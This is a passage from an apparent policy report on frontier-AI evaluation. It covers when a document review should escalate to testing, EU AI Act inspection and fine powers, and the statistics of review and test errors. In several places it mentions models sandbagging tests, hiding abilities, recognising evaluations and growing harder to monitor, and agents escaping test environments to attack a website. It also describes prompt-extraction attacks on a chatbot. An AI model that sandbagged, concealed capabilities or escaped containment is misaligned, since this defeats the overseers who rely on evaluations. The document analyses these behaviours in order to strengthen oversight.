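| Material change | The system or its use has changed since the last test | METR's template calls for a full assessment |
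| Incident | The system, or one like it, has caused harm or come close | OpenAI tightened its rules after the attack on Hugging Face |

These six triggers depend only on the claim and the evidence for it. The law can add others, and a reviewer may also want to escalate because they feel unsure.

Severity is more useful for deciding how much doubt to accept, and should not trigger testing by itself. A claim that a dangerous model runs on an isolated machine concerns a severe harm, but good records and a recent check of the live machine may settle it. If the possible harm is severe, any one of the other five reasons should be enough to escalate. If the harm is minor and easy to reverse, the reviewer can narrow the claim to what the evidence supports without escalating.

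A reviewer who finds a gap or a contradiction should ask the developer about it first, because one email may resolve it. The rules should set a deadline for the answer and specify what happens if no good answer comes. For example, when OpenAI's monitors raise a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. In a document review, the reviewer could give the developer a week and escalate the case if there is still no good answer.

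Material changes and incidents also reopen cases that a reviewer has closed. To make this easier, OpenAI records foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. If the reviewer lists such conditions when clearing the bank's chatbot, the bank's staff will know when to call the reviewer back. An incident can have wider effects than a change to one product. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools and involved a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

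### The cheapest method that can answer the question

A reviewer who decides to escalate still has to choose the next step, which need not be the most expensive test. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from the Chinese company Tencent, propose using the cheapest method that can produce the evidence needed. They distinguish four types of evidence, which the bank's chatbot can illustrate:

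| Evidence | Question about the chatbot | Cheapest suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Signature: a known pattern | Does its server run software with a known flaw? | Automated scan |
| Semantic: the meaning of code or text | Does its code send customers' messages to another company? | Reading the code |
| Behavioural: what happens in use | Can a customer trick it into revealing its hidden instructions? | Testing it in conversation |
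| Statistical: results over many attempts | How often does it resist such tricks? | Hundreds of varied attacks |

Using a method for longer does not help if it cannot produce the right type of evidence. A month spent reading the chatbot's code would not show how often it resists attacks. An unnecessarily powerful method also has disadvantages. Yang and colleagues note that using a language model to look for a publicly exposed flaw would be slower, more expensive and harder to reproduce than a simple scan.

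Yang and colleagues focus on the evidence needed to establish a weakness, so the principle needs some care when the aim is to clear a system. Finding no fault proves less than finding one, so the method that finds a fault with the least effort can be too weak to show that there is none. A single conversation might expose the chatbot's hidden instructions, but showing that it keeps them hidden would take many varied attempts.

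Methods that produce the same type of evidence can also differ in quality. A saturated quiz and a four-week attack by experts both test behaviour, but the quiz would miss many problems that the experts would find. A method is good enough only if it would probably have revealed the danger if it existed.

Starting with the quickest method does not always save labour. Suppose a document review takes two working days and a full test takes 20. If the review settles half of the cases, the average is 2 + (0.5 × 20) = 12 days per case, compared with 20 days for testing every case. If the review settles only 5% of them, the average is 2 + (0.95 × 20) = 21 days, which is longer than testing everything. In general, reviewing first saves labour only if a review that takes *r* days settles more than *r*/*t* of the cases, where *t* is the length of a test in days. Here that threshold is 10%. This calculation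 leaves out the harm from wrong clearances and the help that a good review gives to later testers. But if a claim concerns resistance to attack and the file has no test report, a long document review is probably a waste of time.

### A case that stops and a case that escalates

Two invented cases show how the criteria work together.

An insurance company uses a model to sort letters among nine departments. The supplier claims the tool cannot send customers' letters outside the company. The reviewer receives the current network settings, which show no outside connection, and a dated record of a technician's failed attempts to open several outside websites from the machine.

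An old diagram in the file shows a link to a printing firm. This contradicts the settings, so the reviewer asks about it. The supplier sends a work order showing that an engineer removed the link a month before the technician's check. Nothing has changed since the check, and nobody has reported an incident.

A leak of private letters would be serious, but the claim that the tool cannot send them out depends on the machine's connections, not on how the model behaves. An expert who spent a week trying to persuade the model to send a letter out would add very little evidence. The reviewer clears the claim on condition that nobody adds a connection. This clearance does not cover whether the tool sorts letters correctly, which would need a test.

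In the other case, a start-up sells an assistant that plans experiments for biology laboratories. The company claims that the assistant gives beginners no meaningful help in making a dangerous pathogen. It had decided in advance to require expert testing if the model scored 60% on its 250-question test, and the model scored 58%.

With 250 questions, the 95% margin of error is about six points, so the model's true score could plausibly be between 52% and 64%. The company would need about 2,300 questions to reduce the margin to two points. The file is also inconsistent, because one table counts refusals as wrong answers and another leaves them out. The company says refusals were rare, but it has not kept the logs. Since the test, the company has given the assistant a tool for ordering laboratory supplies.

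The reviewer escalates because the possible harm is severe, the claim concerns behaviour, the evidence is contradictory, and the product has changed. The next team is asked to find out whether refusals hid some of the model's knowledge and whether the ordering tool gets a beginner past a step that advice alone would not. The reviewer does not reject the claim, because the assistant may well be harmless.

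The team can investigate the refusals with little effort by giving a larger set of questions to a version of the model that rarely refuses. A score of 75% would give the team a clear reason to call in experts, while a score of 40% would probably mean that refusals hid little of the model's ability. Even then, the team would need experts to try the ordering tool, because none of the questions covered it. Meanwhile, the company could switch the tool off, as OpenAI restricted Astra before its evaluations were complete.

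### Can a developer write its way past the triggers?

A developer that knows these criteria could try to write a file that meets none of them. It could narrow its claims, call a large change a minor update, leave out its own staff's doubts and describe an incident as a software fault. This is a serious objection because the developer writes most of the file. A reader can also miss a gap that nobody meant to hide. Before the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's reassuring figure for unmonitored traffic would have given a reader little reason to escalate.

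Developers also control many of the rules. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve safety frameworks did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

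The criteria already limit what a developer can gain by withholding evidence. If a missing log leads to testing, the developer can't avoid a test by leaving the log out. To end a review early, the developer has to provide evidence that a dangerous system would probably not have produced. Agreeing on the claims in advance also stops the developer from quietly replacing a broad claim with a narrow one. OpenAI's September 2026 principles for outside audits include an agreed scope and registered safety claims, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026).

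None of this would expose a complete and consistent lie. To catch one, the first tier needs some triggers that the developer does not control, such as incident reports from customers or tests of randomly chosen systems. OpenAI already plans periodic deep dives to check its automated tests. An evaluator could check document reviews in a similar way by sending one in five cleared cases to the testers at random. A developer that submitted one misleading file would still have an 80% chance of avoiding a test, but if it submitted five, its chance of avoiding a test on all of them would be about 33%. Random tests also help the evaluator estimate how often the reviews are wrong.

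Even after escalation, the developer may decide what the evaluators can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four outside assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its arrangement with them over time.

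The objection is therefore strong if every trigger for moving a system from document review to testing depends on the developer's own account, but much weaker if outsiders can also report incidents and choose some systems at random for testing. Starting with a benchmark would not avoid the problem, since a developer can train its model on the test questions or make little effort to bring out the model's abilities.

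## When the law lets a regulator go beyond documents

Most of the tests and reviews described so far took place because a developer agreed to them. Until August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, also needed developers to agree. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model called GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not yet led to access. On August 2 the Commission gained the power under the EU's AI Act to demand both documents and access from developers of general-purpose models. These powers resemble a tiered evaluation, but the Commission doesn't always have to start with documents.

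### Two routes to an evaluation

Under Article 91 of the Act, the European Commission may request the records that a developer has to keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. This is based on the text on the Commission's *Article 91* page, which includes amendments up to July 27, 2026. Some models carry "systemic risk", meaning that they are capable enough for their failures to do damage across the EU. Article 55 requires their developers to carry out adversarial testing and document it, so for these models the first tier, a review of documents, includes test reports.

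Article 92 covers evaluations of the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may carry one out on either of two grounds:

1. To assess whether the developer is complying with the Act, where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
2. To investigate systemic risks, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

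The condition about insufficient information applies only to the first ground. Under the second, the AI Office can ask for access to a model without first requesting any documents. For example, if another company's agents broke out of a test and attacked a website, the AI Office would not have to wait for the company to answer a questionnaire before asking for access.

The AI Office would not have to wait for the panel either. An alert needs at least a simple majority, according to the panel's rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, but the words "in particular" make an alert only one example of a reason to investigate. Summaries of the Act sometimes omit this. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives insufficient information and a panel alert as the two triggers. On that reading, the AI Office could not respond to an incident until the panel had voted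 or a document request had failed.

When the Commission consulted on detailed rules for evaluations, CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry trade association, asked it to clarify that access to a model "is only a measure of last resort". The final rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), do not include this limit and require only that the access be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation.

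### Dialogue, access and fines

Before requesting documents or access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. Before an access request, the dialogue can cover the developer's internal tests, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. The AI Office can use the dialogue to ask questions, which METR found very useful in its reviews of Anthropic. The dialogue is optional, and a developer gains little by prolonging it because the invitation restarts the period in which the Commission can impose a fine. That period is normally five years, and restarts can extend it to at most ten.

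Article 92 allows access through an API (a connection that lets outside software send requests to the model) or by other technical means, including source code. The implementing regulation adds the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access may extend to every level that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation.

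A developer that refuses can face a large fine. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies to ignoring a document request, giving misleading answers and denying access to a model. (Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% or €7.5 million for these refusals, but this does not match the text of Article 101.)

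Even a large fine may not make a company comply quickly. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that neither the Act nor the draft set out when the Commission could impose penalties that grow until a company complies. The final regulation still mentions such penalties without giving grounds or amounts. A company that wants to delay an evaluation until after a launch might therefore accept a single fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep the model off the market if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage.

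### What counts as "insufficient"

The AI Office decides whether the information it has gathered is insufficient. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation defines "insufficient", and no publicly known decision has applied the term to a case.

On a narrow reading, information is insufficient only if the developer failed to answer or left something out. The Commission can already fine developers for that, and under this reading a developer could avoid an evaluation by sending a complete file that proves nothing. On a very broad reading, information is insufficient whenever the Commission has not checked it independently. Developers write most of what is in their files, so almost every file would qualify and the condition would have hardly any effect.

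A reading between these two fits the text best. The purpose of the first route is to assess compliance, so information is insufficient if the AI Office cannot tell from it whether the developer is complying, even if the developer answered every question honestly. How much evidence is enough therefore depends on the duty. The AI Office can check whether a developer has published a summary of its training data by looking for the summary, and whether it carried out adversarial tests by looking at dated logs. But whether the developer has adequately reduced a systemic risk depends partly on how its safeguards behave under attack.

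Suppose the developer of the model behind the bank's chatbot sends complete records of a four-week attack in English. The records show that the developer tested the model, but they don't show whether the safeguards hold in Portuguese. Article 91 lets the Commission ask for "additional information" but does not expressly let it order new tests. If the developer declines to run tests in Portuguese, the AI Office would have a good argument that the records are insufficient and that it may test the model itself.

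The Commission's guidelines suggest that the standard may vary between companies. Christoph reports that companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice will receive more trust, while others can expect more requests and will have to give more detail. Signing may be a fair reason to ask a company fewer routine questions, but it does not make a weak test report more informative, so it should not affect whether a particular file is sufficient. The EU's courts may eventually have to define "sufficient" if a developer challenges a decision that relies on it.

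### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely.

One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The total number of companies is therefore a poor measure of how widely the Commission is investigating dangerous models.

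Article 91 requires developers of general-purpose models to supply the requested information, and Article 101 allows fines if they do not. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could suggest that an answer was voluntary. According to Mondaq, companies do not have to answer a simple request about some AI systems that the AI Office supervises under a different article, but Article 91 has no such exception.

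On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' escapes from test environments, including how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The AI Office was still analysing the replies to its August requests, and she said investigations could follow.

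As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not opened an Article 92 evaluation by the end of November. That month, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell published an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The Commission could have begun an evaluation privately, since the implementing regulation does not require it to announce one or publish the results. Uuk had asked for published summaries in his feedback on the draft regulation.

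The Commission has the legal power to demand employee-level access, but it is still preparing for this work and has not settled how its evaluators would use that access. It is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27, the AI Office invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations. The workshop questions include who should qualify as an evaluator, how much access evaluators should have, and when a developer may redact an evaluator's findings.

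### A stricter ladder for certain high-risk systems

Annex VII of the AI Act contains a second set of rules for moving from documents to tests. These rules apply to certain "high-risk" systems, not to general-purpose models as such. A "notified body" (an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products) assesses the developer's quality management and technical documents before the system goes on sale.

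In the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, the full procedure mainly covers biometric systems, such as face recognition. Developers of these systems must use the procedure if they have not fully applied the relevant official standards, or if no such standards exist. For most other high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, developers assess their own systems. Notified bodies that check products such as medical devices can also use Annex VII's powers over documents, tests and models.

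Suppose a company sells a face-recognition gate and reports 100 errors in 10,000 trials, an error rate of 1%. The report does not break the errors down by age. If 60 of them fell on the 500 participants over 70, the error rate for that group would be 12%. Annex VII gives the notified body four steps:

| Step | Condition | The face-recognition gate |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the documents and, where relevant, the data | The data must be necessary for its task | Notices that the results by age are missing |
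| Require more evidence or further tests | A proper assessment needs them | Asks for the breakdown, or for a new trial if the company did not record ages |
| Carry out its own tests | The developer's tests do not satisfy it | Tries the gate in dim light, because the company used only bright rooms |
| Get access to the trained model, including its parameters | All other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it gives reasons | Looks inside the model for the cause of errors that the tests could not explain |

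The third step is a duty, so a notified body that is not satisfied with the developer's tests cannot just note its doubts and approve the gate. The fourth step is an explicit last resort, which helps in interpreting Article 92. It shows that the EU's lawmakers wrote such a rule when they wanted one, and they did not write one for investigations of systemic risk. Even the compliance route requires only that the documents be insufficient, not that the Commission has tried everything else.

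Annex VII also separates running a system from looking inside it, though people debating general-purpose models often treat the two as one decision. The notified body can test the gate by standing in front of it, without the company having to reveal the system's parameters. The AI Office could likewise start with ordinary API access and ask for weights only if the results leave a specific doubt.

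Developers do not yet have to follow these rules. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements until December 2, 2027 for uses such as biometrics and recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though separate rules apply to systems that public authorities use. A face-recognition gate for shops launched in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without this assessment.

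### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires an audit of whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. An auditor may have to look at tests to find out. If the developer promises in its framework that outside experts will attack every new model for four weeks, the auditor can check whether they did so and on which version. But the duty to test comes from the developer's promise, so a developer with a vague framework has less to prove.

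The Commission's systemic-risk route does not have this limit, because the AI Office can investigate a danger that the developer's framework never mentions.

California's two laws concern evaluators, and could help a company or a regulator find a competent team. But a registered evaluator might only review documents, or might spend a month attacking a model, and neither a registry nor a set of standards for evaluators in itself requires testing. The pending Massachusetts bill would go further, because its evaluations of catastrophic risks would take place on a regular schedule, whether or not a reviewer had first found problems in the documents.

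### Whether documents should come first

One reason to start with documents is proportionality. Most of the companies that received requests in August had to explain why their summaries of training data were missing, and testing their models would not have answered that question. Even when a regulator is checking a safety claim, requesting documents interferes much less with a company than demanding its model weights.

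CCIA Europe also warns of leaks, since source code and weights are valuable trade secrets and one expert might evaluate several competing companies. It objected to switching off logs because developers need them to detect intruders, and the Act itself requires good cybersecurity. Uuk supports the power to have logs switched off because a developer that could watch the evaluation might adjust the model's behaviour. The Commission could reduce both dangers by keeping its own sealed log of what the evaluators did and opening it if it suspected a leak.

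Staff are also scarce. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even Uuk, who wants deep access and strict rules on independence, would let people move straight from AI companies into evaluator jobs until August 2028, because there are so few qualified candidates.

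The case against is based on the limits of what developers know and report. The open letter objects that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Virkkunen has remarked that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, and even an honest company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. A test report can be weak evidence too. Uuk cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging" and that it lacked information it needed to interpret the results.

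Delay is another drawback of requesting information. When Virkkunen spoke to ECO in November, more than ten weeks had passed since the first requests, and the AI Office was still working through the replies. That may be reasonable for a question about copyright, but if developers keep changing a model, the answers may describe a version that is no longer in use.

These arguments support different routes for different questions. When checking compliance, the AI Office should nearly always begin with documents, as the first route requires. After a serious incident, it has good reason to use the second route and request documents and access on the same day. Testers could begin with the behaviour that caused the alarm while colleagues check the documents for other weaknesses. The Act already allows this, but the Commission may have to start with documents even when a test would be better, until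 it has enough evaluators and a secure place for them to work.

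## What stopping at the documents costs in missed dangers

An evaluator who stops at a document review saves the cost of a test but will sometimes clear a dangerous system. Whether the saving is worth it depends on how common dangerous systems are, how often reviewers clear them, and how many of the cleared ones a test would catch. Nobody appears to have published these figures for reviews of frontier models, but simple arithmetic shows which of the figures matter most.

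### When it pays to test a cleared system

Suppose reviewers examine many systems whose developers all make the same safety claim. A system is unsafe if the claim is false. The calculation starts from three probabilities:

- *p* is the chance that a system is unsafe before anyone reads its file.
- *b* is the chance that reviewers clear an unsafe system.
- *g* is the chance that reviewers clear a safe system.

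A share *pb* of all the systems is unsafe and cleared, and a share (1 − *p*)*g* is safe and cleared. The chance that a cleared system is unsafe, *q*, is therefore:

*q* = *pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*g*)

A clearance multiplies the odds of danger by *b*/*g*. This ratio expresses numerically whether the file would look different if the system were unsafe.

Suppose testers would catch the danger in a share *d* of the unsafe systems that reviewers cleared. Each catch avoids a loss *L*, and each test costs *C*. Testers may also raise a false alarm about a safe system, with probability *f* and at a cost *F*. Testing a cleared system then pays if:

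*qdL* > *C* + (1 − *q*)*fF*

The left side is the average loss that a test avoids. The right side is the cost of the test plus the average cost of false alarms.

Doctors use a similar rule to decide whether to test a patient. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains the "test threshold", the probability of disease above which a test is worth doing. The formula for this threshold is the same as the rule above with *C* set to zero. De Rooij and colleagues add that a costly or harmful test may not be worth doing for a patient just above the threshold.

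The threshold falls steeply as the possible harm grows. In a South African study, it was 8.2% for a stable hospital patient with HIV and possible tuberculosis, but 0.08% for an unstable one.

Intuition can be a poor guide to such thresholds. Most doctors said they would treat a patient for tuberculosis only if the probability of disease was at least 20% to 50%, but calculations put the threshold at about 2% to 3%. This may be because doctors give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent. Evaluators who worry about burdening a developer with a needless test could make a similar mistake, so they should write down their estimates of *L* and *C* before they see the file.

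### An example with 1,000 systems

In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe. Reviewers clear 30% of the unsafe systems (*b* = 0.3) and 80% of the safe ones (*g* = 0.8), and escalate the rest:

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Escalated | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| All systems | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The review has reduced the chance of danger from 10% to 4% among the cleared systems, and raised it to 28% among the escalated ones. If testers catch 80% of unsafe systems, the evaluator could choose between these policies:

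| Policy | Tests | Unsafe systems missed |
|---|---|---|
| Test 250 systems at random, without a review | 250 | 80 |
| Test the 250 escalated systems | 250 | 44 |
| Test all 1,000 systems | 1,000 | 20 |
| Block the 250 escalated systems without testing them | 0 | 30 |

The review is very useful when tests are scarce. With 250 tests, the evaluator catches 56 unsafe systems by following the reviewers' advice and only 20 by choosing at random. A test is seven times as likely to catch a danger in an escalated system as in a cleared one, so the evaluator should test the escalated systems first.

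Testing the 750 cleared systems as well would catch another 24 unsafe ones, or about one for every 31 tests. If false alarms cost nothing, the extra testing is worthwhile when a miss costs more than about 31 times as much as a test. If testers wrongly flag 5% of safe systems as unsafe, and each false alarm costs as much as ten tests, a miss has to cost more than about 46 times as much as a test.

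Blocking every escalated system misses fewer dangers than testing them, because testers fail to catch 14 of the 70 unsafe systems that reviewers rightly doubted. But blocking them all also stops 180 safe systems. A better remedy is to check whether each clean test addresses the reviewer's doubt. If a reviewer escalated the bank's chatbot because nobody had tried it in Portuguese, a clean test in English is no reason to clear it.

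Medical screening involves the same trade-off. In *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022) simulated COVID-19 testing of 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected, assuming that a rapid test finds 70% of infections and a laboratory test finds 90%. Retesting only people with a positive rapid test takes 16,400 laboratory tests and leaves 7,400 infections undetected. Retesting only people with a negative rapid test leaves 600 undetected, but it takes 83,600 laboratory tests and raises false positives from 48 to 3,952.

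### How rarity and severity change the answer

The same review can justify stopping in one group of systems and not in another. The table keeps the reviewers and testers as they were in the example and changes only how common unsafe systems are:

| Unsafe before review | Unsafe after clearance | Testing pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 331 tests |
| 10% | 4% | 31 tests |
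| 30% | 13.8% | 9 tests |

Reviewers of simple tools for sorting letters might reasonably stop at the documents. If they were judging whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks, they might, with the same skill, have to send every cleared system to the testers.

Severity can matter even more than rarity. Suppose a test costs $500,000 and a missed danger could cost $1 billion, one of the thresholds for severe harm in OpenAI's framework for the EU code. A miss would then cost 2,000 times as much as a test. Ignoring false alarms, testing is worth the money unless the chance that a cleared system is dangerous is below about one in 1,600. If 10% of systems are unsafe to begin with, reviewers could reach that level only by clearing fewer than one in 200 of the unsafe ones, which seems very unlikely if all they do is read documents.

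This calculation assumes that every unsafe system would cause the full loss. If only one in 100 would, the expected cost of a miss is $10 million, the price of 20 tests, and stopping after a clearance is reasonable at *q* = 4%. While testers are scarce, *C* should also include the value of the other tests they could have run. An evaluator with too few testers can rank the systems by *qdL* and test the highest-ranked first.

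### When a clearance tells the evaluator nothing

If reviewers clear 80% of both unsafe and safe systems, they clear 80 unsafe systems and 720 safe ones. Of the 800 cleared systems, 10% are unsafe, the same share as before the review. The 200 escalated systems include 20 unsafe ones, as 200 systems chosen at random would on average.

Reviewers like these might still look careful, because they escalate a fifth of the files, perhaps for missing signatures or badly labelled tables, and may give good reasons each time. But those faults are no more common in the files of dangerous systems than in those of safe ones. A review makes a cleared system safer to accept only if *b* is lower than *g*, so an evaluator who knows only how often reviewers escalate cannot tell whether the review works.

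A document review can even mislead if reviewers clear unsafe systems more often than safe ones. This might happen if the developers of the most capable models also employ the best writers. If reviewers cleared 90% of unsafe systems and 80% of safe ones, a system with a 10% chance of being dangerous before review would have about an 11% chance after being cleared.

### When testers miss what reviewers missed

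The example assumed that testers catch 80% of the unsafe systems that reviewers had cleared. They may catch far fewer, because whatever misled the reviewers can mislead them too. If a model sandbagged in the developer's tests, the reviewers will have read about low scores, and new testers may see the same. Reviewers and testers may also have the same idea of how an attacker would behave, and so overlook the same method of attack.

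If testers catch only 40% of the unsafe systems that passed review, testing all 750 cleared systems finds 12 of the 30 unsafe ones instead of 24. The extra testing is then worthwhile only if a miss costs at least 62.5 times as much as a test, twice the earlier figure. At a detection rate of 20%, the threshold rises to 125 times. The case for testing weakens as testers catch fewer unsafe systems, even though the cleared systems are just as dangerous.

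The testers' overall detection rate may hide this problem. Suppose they catch 80% of 100 unsafe systems but only 40% of the 30 that reviewers cleared. They must then have caught 68 of the 70 that reviewers escalated, or 97%. An evaluator who measured their skill only on escalated systems would therefore greatly overestimate the share of cleared ones they would catch. Pokharel and colleagues describe the same effect in medicine. When two tests tend to agree, the second finds a larger share of the infections that the first found than of those it missed.

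According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, researchers commonly assume that the errors of different medical tests are independent because this simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers do not usually report how the errors are related. Two rounds of a test that each find 90% of cancers would together find 99% if their errors were independent, but only 90% if both rounds missed the same patients. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* advises trying a range of values for the overlap, from low to high, if nobody has measured it.

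An evaluator can also reduce the overlap. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on animal diseases, notes that tests based on similar principles tend to be wrong about the same animals. For the bank's chatbot, training a copy of the model directly on hacking tasks would be a better second tier than repeating the developer's questions, because it might reveal an ability that the model had hidden in every earlier test.

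### Measuring how often reviewers are wrong

An evaluator cannot learn *b* by testing only the escalated systems, because the dangerous systems that reviewers wrongly cleared were never escalated. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented cancer screening programme. Of 500 patients scanned, 100 have abnormal scans and 400 have normal ones. Doctors biopsy 75 of the patients with abnormal scans and find cancer in 50. They biopsy 40 of those with normal scans and find cancer in five.

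A researcher who counts only the patients with biopsies will conclude that the scan finds 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But most patients with normal scans never had a biopsy. If the 40 who did are typical, all 400 patients with normal scans include about 50 with cancer, and the scan finds only 57% of all cancers. The share it misses, which corresponds to *b* in a document review, is then 43%, not 9%.

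Testing cleared systems at random solves this problem and also helps catch misleading files. If evaluators instead picked the systems with the most suspicious files, they would probably find more danger than is typical of cleared systems. In the example with 1,000 systems, an evaluator might randomly test 75 of the 750 cleared ones. On average, three of the 75 would be unsafe, and testers would catch two or three.

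With so few discoveries, luck has a large effect on the estimate of *b*. If testers catch two unsafe systems in the sample, the evaluator allows for the 80% detection rate and estimates that about 25 of the 750 cleared systems are unsafe. The evaluator also estimates that 70 of the escalated systems are unsafe, so the estimate of *b* is 26%. If testers catch four, the estimate rises to 42%. There is about an 8% chance that they catch none, in which case the estimate falls to zero.

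Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published research. One study, after correcting for verification bias, reported that a screening test for cervical cancer found 100% of cases. If one participant with a negative result had turned out to have the disease, the corrected figure would have been 70%.

### What a clean sample can prove

When testers find no danger in any sampled system, the evaluator can still calculate an upper limit on *q*. If the tests are perfect, the calculation is the same as for repeated clean runs of one model, with systems in place of runs. The 95% upper limit after *n* clean tests is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small. After 75 clean tests, the limit is about 4%.

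Veterinarians use this reasoning to show that a disease is absent. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, explain that absolute proof would require a perfect test of every animal. Instead, researchers choose a "design prevalence", the level of infection they want to rule out, and calculate how many animals to test. For example, a planned survey of African swine fever on Atauro Island, in Timor-Leste, called for 29 random samples from a population of 5,000. According to *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology*, 29 negative results would rule out an infection rate of 10% at the usual 5% error level.

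Imperfect tests require larger samples because some clean results may be wrong. If testers catch a share *d* of unsafe systems, the upper limit on the danger rate after *n* clean results is roughly 3/(*nd*). Ruling out a danger rate of 4% takes 74 clean results if the tests are perfect, 93 if testers catch 80% of unsafe systems, and 186 if they catch 40%.

There are too few frontier models to reach these numbers. If reviewers cleared 12 in a year and perfect tests of all 12 found nothing, the upper limit on *q* would still be 22%. An evaluator could count claims instead of models. METR graded 36 claims in its three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and if perfect tests had confirmed all of them, the limit would be about 8%. But several of those claims concerned the same model and relied on the same assessment, so one hidden flaw could make many of them false. Meletis and colleagues describe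 a similar complication with cattle, whose chance of infection differs between farms.

Combining results from several years would make the sample larger but less relevant. Reviewers might have caught most of the dangerous models in 2024 because those models were bad at hiding anything, and might do much worse with models that recognise tests. Developers also learn what reviewers look for and change how they write their files. A value of *b* measured on old models is only a rough guide to new ones, and is probably too optimistic if the models have become better at concealment.

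Evaluators could also measure *b* using systems they know to be unsafe. They could collect the files of 40 systems where testers later found a serious danger, remove everything written after the discovery, mix them with files of systems that passed, and give them to reviewers who do not know the results. If the reviewers cleared 12 of the 40, *b* would be about 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 45%. This needs no new tests, and evaluators can repeat it whenever the reviewers or their methods change. But it leaves out dangers that the testers never found, so the real *b* could be higher.

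### Deciding after each test

An evaluator who tests a sample of cleared systems can decide after each result whether to continue, rather than fixing the number of tests in advance. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a method for doing this, in which testing stops once the evidence is strong enough.

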